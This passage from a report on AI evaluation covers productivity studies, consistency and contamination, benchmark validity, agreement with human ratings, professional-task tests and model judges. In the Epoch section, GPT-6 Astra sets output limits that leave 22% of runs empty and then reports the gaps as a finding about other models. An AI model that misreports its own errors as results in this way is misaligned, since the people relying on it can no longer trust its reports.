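METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the new estimates, because the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part.

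The developers did have some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had expected a substantial one, compared with 6% overall.

People's reports of their own gains are much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both could be true, because someone might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, even if the dashboard isn't important to their project. A large speedup on some tasks also produces a smaller speedup on the whole job. If AI triples a person's speed on half of their work, the whole job takes two thirds as long, so they work only 1.5 times as fast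 overall. METR (2026) also analysed records of seven employees' work with the coding agent Claude Code, and estimated that it had saved time by factors of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks involved. For this kind of reason, METR treated those figures as an upper bound on the true benefit.

Two other findings cast doubt on the survey answers. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

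Using AI can create extra work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. The data can't prove that AI was the cause. Still, a developer who finishes sooner but leaves a colleague with more to check could honestly report a benefit that the team as a whole doesn't get.

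### Helpful mistakes and unhelpful proofs

Even in mathematics, where an answer is usually either right or wrong, a correct reply may not help the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023) describes an experiment in which people worked on proofs with three language models and rated the replies for correctness and helpfulness. The two ratings generally rose together, but not always. For instance, a reply with an algebra mistake could still point someone to the right theorem, and a correct reply could just repeat a definition they already know.

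Expert mathematicians who examined the models in detail found algebra errors, long-winded answers and too much reliance on memorised solutions, and warned that mistakes could be subtle. Current models are far better at mathematics, so errors should now make answers unhelpful less often. But a correct proof still doesn't help a student much if it skips the step they are stuck on.

### Right once, but not every time

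In November 2026, Google researchers published a benchmark designed to test consistency (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They scored 100% when they had several attempts and any correct answer counted. When they had to answer every version of a question correctly on every attempt, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. One of the weaker models scored 18.6% under the same rule.

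The score falls partly because a single wrong answer fails a whole family. Sixteen wrong answers out of 544 are only 3%, but if each is in a different family, 16 of the 136 families fail, or 12%. The strict score measures how often someone could rely on a model for a whole type of task, so it isn't a better estimate of accuracy than the ordinary score.

These models probably do better on everyday questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in the spring of 2026, and chose ones where a failure would look absurd. The models were also especially weak on images. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less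 with images than with text.

An average score can hide occasional failures and a weakness in one skill. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% across models, even as overall accuracy rose. A company that wanted a model to count the stock on its shelves would learn little from the overall score.

Benchmarks report average performance, but users tend to notice the failures, partly because they use a model so often. If errors are independent, someone who asks 50 questions of a model that is right 97% of the time has a 78% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. They usually can't tell in advance which answers will be wrong, so they may have to check all 50.

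A mistake can also take far more time to fix than a correct answer saves. For example, each correct answer might save a user five minutes, while each mistake takes two hours to fix.

| Accuracy | Average time saved per question |
|---|---|
| 95% | −1.25 minutes |
| 97% | 1.25 minutes |
| 99% | 3.75 minutes |

At 95%, this user would be better off without the model. The table also shows that a small improvement near the top of a benchmark can help users a lot. Going from 97% to 99% triples the benefit, though the gain might look negligible on a chart.

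Small error rates matter even more for agents because they carry out many steps without supervision. One mistake can ruin the whole task unless the agent detects and corrects it.

### Questions that a model has already seen

A benchmark score can also be too high because the test questions and their answers leaked into the model's training data. Evaluators call this contamination. If a share s of the questions has leaked, and the model remembers all of those answers, then

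score = s + (1 − s) × accuracy on new questions

A model that gets 60% of new questions right will score 70% on a test if a quarter of the questions leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. People who bring it new problems will still get the right answer only 60% of the time.

Benchmark problems are hard to keep out of training data because many are online, and most pretraining text comes from the internet. SWE-bench Verified is particularly exposed because it uses problems that open-source projects have already fixed in public, so a model may have seen the accepted solution during training.

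But contamination can't explain the medical trial's results. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios so that the models could not have seen them, and the models on their own still named relevant conditions nearly every time.

One defence is to keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for their benchmark and have published only 112 of the 544. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for errors, and errors can be common among the hardest questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a test of twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve missed 107 of them. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of those 107. Doctors might disagree with some of its verdicts, but the ranking of the twelve models stayed the same when the researchers removed these 65 questions and 60 other doubtful ones.

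Questions with wrong official answers could help evaluators detect whether a benchmark has leaked into a model's training data. A model that works out its answers should often disagree with the wrong official ones, so a model that repeatedly matches them may well have memorised the test.

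## Can human ratings show whether a benchmark is valid?

A benchmark with correct answers and no leaked questions can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Developers often defend a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models much as people do. That is useful evidence, but its strength depends on which models they compared, how noisy the ratings were and what they claim the benchmark measures.

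### What would make a test of reasoning valid?

Suppose a developer writes 500 multiple-choice logic puzzles and calls them a test of reasoning. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning ability directly, so the developer has to argue that the score is good evidence of it. The strength of that evidence is the test's construct validity, an idea that comes from psychological testing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several parts of it, four of which matter most here. (Bean also led the trial of medical chatbots.)

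- Content validity is the degree to which the questions cover the whole ability. If the puzzles test only deduction, they leave out planning, working out causes and noticing that a question can't be answered.
- Convergent validity means that scores agree with other tests of the same ability. Models that do well on the puzzles should also do well on other reasoning tests.
- Discriminant validity means that scores agree less with tests of different abilities. If the puzzles rank models exactly as a history quiz does, they may not be measuring reasoning in particular.
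- Criterion validity means that scores agree with an outside standard that people already accept, such as how often a model finds the real cause of a fault in a machine.

A correlation can't establish content validity, which requires someone to read the questions. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that makes this reading easier by searching many benchmarks for questions relevant to a particular use.

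Human ratings are the usual outside standard for checking a benchmark, but they suit some claims much better than others. People's votes come very close to measuring which chatbot people will like, so they are a good check on a benchmark meant to predict that, but they are only indirect evidence of whether a benchmark measures reasoning.

### Checking one imperfect measure against another

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) reports that developers most often validate a new benchmark by showing that it agrees with established ones, and that they have no standard procedure for doing so. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) reports that researchers have checked the construct validity of few benchmarks, if any, so the established ones may themselves be invalid.

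Human ratings alone can't show whether a benchmark is valid, because people miss factual errors and favor longer and more confident answers. When ratings and benchmark scores disagree, a developer has to decide which is wrong.

*LiveBench* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.91 between its benchmark scores and Chatbot Arena scores. Some of Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better with voters than on the benchmark, and the developers suggested that voters may have liked their style. This is plausible, but the reasoning is circular if the developers treat agreement with voters as evidence for the benchmark and blame any disagreement on the voters. They would need separate evidence about style, such as votes on answers with the same content written in different ways.

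### Four chatbots and 160 benchmarks

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for trusting benchmarks. They tested four versions of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the chatbots' responses with those of GPT-3.5, using 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale. They sorted these ratings into 55 categories and correlated each benchmark's scores with the ratings in each category.

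Most benchmarks correlated strongly with human ratings, including multiple-choice tests that look nothing like a conversation, such as ARC and MMLU's nutrition and sociology sections.

There were exceptions. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings on safety and on prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers. The researchers suggest that more capable models may overstep more easily in these areas, or that the safety benchmarks are poor. Ratings for help with language and for open question answering had little connection with scores on most benchmarks, which surprised the researchers because some of the benchmarks test open question answering.

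All 8,800 of the study's correlations come from the same four chatbots. Thousands of extra conversations make each chatbot's average more precise, but each correlation still has only four data points. If two unrelated measures are normally distributed, their correlation across four models is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so it would exceed 0.8 by chance one time in ten. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) relays advice to use at least ten models, and gives the standard error of a rank correlation as about 0.27 for 15 models when the true correlation is near zero. For four models, the usual approximation, 1/√(n − 1), gives a standard error of 0.58.

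The four chatbots also had the same kind of training and differed mainly in size, so any two measures that rise with size will correlate across them. If people rated the chatbots 3.0, 3.3, 3.7 and 4.0, those ratings would have a correlation of 0.95 with the number of parameters, even though a parameter count is not a valid test of conversation.

Having so few models also affects the more elaborate analyses. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions accounted for all the correlations, and interpreted them as general ability plus some more specific abilities. But four models can't produce more than three dimensions, whatever the benchmarks measure, because once the average is subtracted, only three of the four scores can vary freely.

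The researchers also predicted each chatbot's ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three. The predictions were generally close, but with about 150 benchmarks and only three chatbots, countless formulas fit those three chatbots' ratings perfectly, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the result. Their study shows that benchmarks and human preferences mostly rose together as Meta made one kind of chatbot larger, but it can't show whether the benchmarks would correctly rank similar-sized models from different companies.

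### Why agreement fades among similar models

A correlation depends on how much the models differ as well as how many there are. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.95 with Arena scores over all models, and the Arena scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. The Arena scores predicted by a best-fit straight line then have a standard deviation of 95 points, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 31 points.

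Now take a group of models whose benchmark scores vary only a fifth as much. The line accounts for a standard deviation of 19 points in this group, but the scatter is still 31, so the correlation falls to 0.52. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. The general formula is

r in the group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation over all models and u is the group's spread of benchmark scores as a fraction of the full spread.

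| Spread of benchmark scores | If r is 0.95 over all models | If r is 0.80 over all models |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| A fifth | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| A tenth | 0.29 | 0.13 |

If both measures are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.95 means that the model with the higher benchmark score also has the higher human rating in 90% of pairs. At a correlation of 0.52, this falls to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark is as good as before, but the evaluator is using it to separate models that are much closer together.

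In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real data. They studied automatic evaluators such as AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares each chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model. They measured agreement with Chatbot Arena by Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of model pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then repeated the calculation using only pairs whose automatic scores were within 2 points of each other (0.5 for MT-Bench), about the size of the improvements that researchers typically report.

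| Evaluator | τ over all pairs | τ over close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 |

Ignoring ties, the corrected version of AlpacaEval matched voters' preferences on about 93% of all pairs but only 60% of close ones. More than 90% of recent papers on training models with preference data reported results from AlpacaEval alone. If a researcher used it to announce a two-point improvement, the chance that voters would agree was only slightly better than even.

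These figures describe 2024 models and automatic evaluators of open-ended answers. Xu and colleagues left out tests with objective answers, so the exact numbers may not apply to those tests. But a restricted range of scores can lower correlations on any benchmark.

### Noisy ratings and shared biases

Some of the disagreement over close pairs probably comes from the voters. Xu and colleagues took 55,000 published Arena votes and ranked models only by their results against a single reference model, repeating this for ten reference models. These rankings matched the official Arena ranking poorly (τ between 0.40 and 0.58), even though both were based on human votes. Most automatic evaluators matched the official ranking more closely, though their agreement was calculated on different sets of models. Chance may explain part of the mismatch, because each reference model had only about 3,400 to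 7,400 contests, spread over many opponents.

Reliability puts a number on this kind of noise. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than from luck. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise with new raters and prompts, it would be the correlation they should expect between the two sets of results. Low reliability weakens any correlation that the measure has with another:

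observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose a benchmark with a reliability of 0.9 tracks quality perfectly apart from random error, but the human ratings have a reliability of only 0.4. The observed correlation between the benchmark and the ratings will be √(0.4 × 0.9), or 0.6. Someone who expected a valid benchmark to reach 0.9 would wrongly reject it. If the ratings also had a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.6 would mean a true correlation of only 0.67, and the benchmark would be mediocre. An evaluator who doesn't know how reliable the ratings are can't tell these cases apart.

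More ratings help. If evaluators average k times as many independent ratings, then

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Tripling the number of ratings would raise their reliability from 0.4 to 0.67, and the perfect benchmark's observed correlation from 0.6 to 0.77.

Reliability also falls when the models are similar, because the real differences between them are smaller but the noise is the same. Ratings with a reliability of 0.9 across all models have a reliability of only 0.26 in a group with a fifth of the real spread. Correcting the same correlation for both range and noise can count the noise twice, because the scatter in the earlier formula already includes it.

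A bias that two measures share raises the correlation between them, whereas random errors lower it. Suppose half of the variation in human ratings comes from quality and half from the length of answers. Half of the variation in a model judge's scores also comes from length, and the rest comes from something unrelated to quality. If these influences are independent, the two measures will have a correlation of 0.5, even though the judge's scores contain no information about quality. Collecting more ratings would not remove this false agreement.

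According to *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), model judges often agree because they rely on the same surface features, including formatting and a confident tone. When researchers gave them relevant knowledge, the judges' overall agreement fell by 21% to 34%, though it rose for education and academic writing, where professionals have shared standards.

### Do reasoning tests measure reasoning?

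A reasoning benchmark's agreement with human ratings is weak evidence that it measures reasoning in particular if tests of other abilities agree with those ratings too. They probably do, because benchmarks on different subjects rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

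Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and left out eight because of saturation or problems with answer formats. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. So the developer of the logic puzzles could show excellent convergent validity and still have no evidence that the puzzles measure reasoning rather than knowledge.

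In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. When the researchers classified scoring format only by whether a model was the judge, subject no longer predicted agreement. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) also links agreement between benchmarks to question format. Two puzzle tests with model judges might therefore agree for reasons unrelated to the puzzles.

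Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than their stated subject. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias.

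This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Developers tend to improve both at once, and Desai and colleagues didn't separate out the general ability that may raise all of a model's scores.

### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Latent-factor analysis, a method from psychology, is one way to look for separate abilities. It assumes that a few unobserved abilities produce a model's scores on many tests:

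x = L × f + e

Here x is the list of a model's test scores, and f is its level of each ability, or factor. L holds the loadings, which describe how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is the part of each score specific to that test. A program uses only the scores to estimate the loadings that best explain why some tests correlate.

For example, if two puzzle tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single shared factor, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A history quiz that depends only on an unrelated factor should not correlate with either. But if larger models do better on all three tests, factor analysis may produce one large factor that mostly reflects model size.

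*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that this has happened in earlier research. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic tasks. In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Model size alone explained 47% of the differences in that factor.

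Kearns then let model size influence the abilities directly and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the guessing rate and near 100%. With these changes, he found three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One was strongest on tasks such as counting objects and reading tables. Another involved sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes, with some logical deduction. The smallest involved keeping track of changes over several steps. If these are real abilities, a single score for "reasoning" could hide important differences between models.

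The evidence that including size improved the analysis is mixed. With the curve but without size, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. Adding size improved the measures of fit that penalise complexity but slightly worsened the others.

A stronger test is whether the factors predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. Kearns's method predicted these scores better than an existing alternative on 12 of 19 tasks, and its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the alternative. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, on working out when events could have happened.

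The analysis included no human ratings. If researchers added them as another column of scores, they could see which of these abilities correlate with higher ratings and how much of the variation in ratings is unrelated to any of them.

### What benchmark developers leave out

No statistical method can show that a test measures reasoning if its developers haven't defined reasoning. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Almost every benchmark had a weakness in at least one area.

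| What the developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were trying to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects | 35% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because reviewers had to make judgements about each paper. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

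Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Developers should define what they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative questions and be open about the limits of reused material. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse models' errors and explain why the benchmark is valid. Their checklist includes comparisons with existing evaluations of similar abilities, but doesn't require agreement with general human ratings.

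Two examples show how these problems affect tests of reasoning. The AIME mathematics contest doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score may therefore not predict how well it handles awkward numbers. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires reading, arithmetic and logic, so a wrong answer could come from any of the three. The review judges GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but recommends more care when using it to make claims about logical reasoning. An analysis of the errors could show how often models failed for each reason.

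### What a high correlation supports

Suppose scores on the 500 logic puzzles correlate at 0.95 with human ratings across 50 models of widely varying ability. The developer can fairly claim that a model with a much higher score will probably get better ratings from similar people on similar prompts. The puzzles are therefore a cheap way to discard weak models before paying people to judge the rest.

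The correlation doesn't show that the puzzles measure reasoning, since scores on a history quiz might correlate with human ratings just as well. It is also weak evidence that people would notice a two-point gain, and it doesn't show that training a model on puzzles would make people like it more. In the *RSI Arena* experiment, later changes in benchmark scores had no clear relationship with changes in human ratings. Even if a model scores well on both measures, people may not benefit from using it, as the medical trial showed for high test scores.

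A low correlation wouldn't prove that the puzzles were a bad test either. People sometimes prefer a fluent argument to a sound one, and when they do, scores on a valid test of reasoning should differ from their ratings. The developer could learn more by asking logicians to check the models' arguments step by step, with enough time to find the mistakes, and seeing whether puzzle scores predict the logicians' verdicts better than history quiz scores do.

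## How have evaluators changed their methods?

Evaluators have looked for affordable ways to get careful judgements, because a panel of logicians with plenty of time would judge a model's arguments better than casual voters do but would cost far more. They compare models' work with that of professionals, write down in advance what a good answer must contain, and use other models to replace or help human graders. They also merge many benchmarks into one scale, so that they can still measure progress after any one benchmark saturates.

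### Comparing models with professionals

Exam questions are easy to mark but don't resemble most people's work. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of tasks modelled on professional work. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts then devised 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, which take professionals an average of seven hours each. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a customer's request and a price spreadsheet.

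A model and a professional each produce the finished files. Other experts then compare the two and choose one or declare a tie. In OpenAI's first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. It did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%.

As on Arena, the apparent gap between two models depends on how ties are counted. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 on a very high reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. Adding ties to wins puts them three points apart, at 74% and 71%. If each tie counts as half a win, they are 6.5 points apart, at 67% and 60.5%.

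GDPval avoids the narrowness of multiple-choice tests, but its tasks are still better specified than real work. Each one comes with all the instructions and files it needs, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can clarify a request with the client or find the right spreadsheet among dozens of irrelevant ones. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more tasks to AI, not that AI can do whole jobs.

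They also point out that little is known about how the experts make their comparisons. One expert may check a report's figures, as a paying customer would, while another who is in a hurry may choose the better-looking document.

Comparing every model with the same professional's work also creates the fixed-baseline problem, in which win rates stop separating models that nearly always win. The company Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval that compares models with each other and reports Elo scores. These scores can keep rising as models improve, but they can't show how close a model is to a professional because this version leaves out the human work. It also uses a model, Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge.

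Results depend heavily on which work evaluators choose. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, mostly involving design, video, audio or other media. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In February 2026, the top score was 4% on this index and 74% on GDPval.

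Scores on the index have risen since it first came out, when the best system scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The new tests also used better supporting software, so the models may not account for all of the increase.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI affects some parts of the economy far more than others. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. That is reasonable for tracking what the most expensive models can newly do, but an estate agent deciding whether to use AI would learn more from GDPval.

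### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An employer can avoid some of these problems by testing models on work it already knows how to judge. Epoch AI did this in October 2026, when it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

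Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch staff judged AI models' results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

Some of the failures were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Models generally did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

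A score of 65% doesn't mean automation is 65% complete. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average score | Work that meets all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily, but the share of work that needs no correction is tiny at first and then increases quickly. This may be one reason employers see little benefit from a model that scores well. It also means the benefit could arrive suddenly.

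Epoch dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first attempt, and staff have partly automated that work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult but lowers the average score. The average then covers only tasks that models haven't mastered, so it doesn't measure how much of Epoch's total work AI could do.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard for an employee. The result is a useful check on benchmark scores because it comes from work that Epoch needs done, but it covers a handful of tasks at one research organisation.

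### Turning a judgement into points

Two people can call an answer "good" and mean different things. A rubric, like those that physicians wrote for HealthBench, reduces this problem by dividing the grader's judgement into several smaller ones.

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) applied the method to business decisions. They recruited 47 experts, who wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. A typical question is about 200 words long. Its author also wrote a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do, such as naming the main risks or estimating costs.

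Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. The procedure had four steps:

1. The expert scored the answer from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities: knowledge of the field, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication and practicality.
2. The expert marked each checklist item as a hit (one point), partial (half a point) or a miss (zero).
3. The expert ranked all the answers to the question by preference.
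4. The researchers counted an answer as having solved the question if its average score on the five qualities was at least 3 and it earned at least 60% of the checklist points.

One question asked for a memo about whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. Across the five qualities, one expert gave a model's memo an average of 4.2 and the other gave it 1.8. Both found that it missed most of the checklist, awarding it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. The two averages combine to 3.0, so the memo would just pass on general quality. It fails because it earned only 22% of the checklist points.

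The same pattern appears across the whole study. Two experts' quality scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29, while their checklist scores correlated at 0.52. By the formula for combining independent ratings, averaging two experts' scores gives a reliability of about 0.45 for quality and 0.68 for the checklist. The checklist was more specific and gave more consistent results, but experts using it could only give credit for what the question's author had thought to include.

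Individual grades were noisy, but averages over many questions were reliable. Arnal and colleagues found that 150 questions would have been more than enough to rank the six models reliably. An expert took about five hours to grade all six answers to a question, so having two experts grade each of the 150 questions would have taken about 1,500 hours, compared with more than 4,000 for the full study.

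For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote their own ideal answers, which other experts graded blind alongside the models'.

| Results on the 33 questions | Human experts | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 92.4% | 39.4% |
| Average quality score (out of 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 |
| Checklist points earned | 94.9% | 54.8% |
| Chosen as the best of seven answers | 74.2% | 9.1% |

On all 413 questions Fable 5 solved 56.9%, but comparing that figure with the experts' 92.4% would mix two sets of questions.

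The gap between experts and Fable 5 looks small on the quality scale but very large on the checklist. This is partly because the people who wrote the ideal answers had also written the checklists so, unlike the models, they knew exactly what graders would look for. A different expert answering the same question might well have left out several items.

The researchers also selected questions that were difficult for models. Question writers had to keep rewriting a question or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, earned no more than 60% of the points when graded by another model. This took about 30 attempts on average. The absolute scores are therefore a poor measure of how well models handle an ordinary business question.

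The blind preferences are better evidence that the experts' answers were superior, because an author's knowledge of the checklist doesn't guarantee that other people will like the answer. However, the checklist could still have influenced which answer the graders preferred, since they had it in front of them.

### When a model replaces the grader

Few evaluators can pay for thousands of hours of expert time. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, which works poorly when a question has many good answers. On 32 of the EuroExec questions, BLEU ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first of the six models, while the experts ranked it third.

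A model judge can read the question, the answer and the rubric, and fill in the same form as a human grader. Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade the whole dataset this way.

| Model | Quality, experts | Quality, model judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
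| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, but its quality scores were further apart. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.82 points for the judge and 1.10 for the experts, so a developer relying on the judge would overestimate the size of an improvement. Arnal and colleagues conclude that the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. That is true of the quality scores, but on the checklist the judge was stricter than the experts with every model.

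On individual questions, the judge agreed with each expert more than the experts agreed with one another. Kendall's τ was 0.34 between two experts' preference rankings and 0.47 between the judge's and an expert's. Ignoring ties, two experts put a pair of answers in the same order 67% of the time, while the judge and an expert did so about 73% of the time.

Arnal and colleagues reject the conclusion that the judge represents the average expert better than a single expert does. They attribute the judge's higher agreement to its more extreme scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because τ depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching a scale doesn't change.

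Consistency is a more likely reason. Suppose each expert's scores correlate at 0.6 with the opinion that experts share, and the rest of the variation is personal taste or chance. Two experts' scores will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If a steadier judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with the shared opinion, they will correlate at 0.48 with each expert's. But the judge could also reach this level of agreement by relying on something that usually accompanies good answers, such as a thorough-looking structure. Its agreement with experts would then fall if a developer trained a model to produce the structure without the substance.

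Agreement between model and human judges also varies by task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco et al., 2025) describes JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human judgements about language, and compares them with judgements from 11 models. Some models were reliable on some tasks, but none was reliable on all of them. The models generally matched non-experts better than experts, and judged human-written text better than machine-written text. Both findings count against replacing experts with models to grade AI output. The models tested are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the need to check a judge on the task it will be used for.

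Checking facts is probably easier for a model judge than rating overall quality. In APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, a model checks each answer for a list of specific facts. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable because the items are fairly objective.

### Deciding whether a judge is good enough

An evaluator who finds 75% agreement between a model and a doctor doesn't know whether that is good until they know how often doctors agree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this comparison into a formal procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people and a modest sample of items that they have all rated. For three doctors, it works like this:

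1. Set aside one doctor's ratings.
2. For each item, see whether the model's rating or that doctor's is closer to the ratings of the other two. Both get credit for a tie.
3. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as the doctor, and how often the doctor did at least as well as the model.
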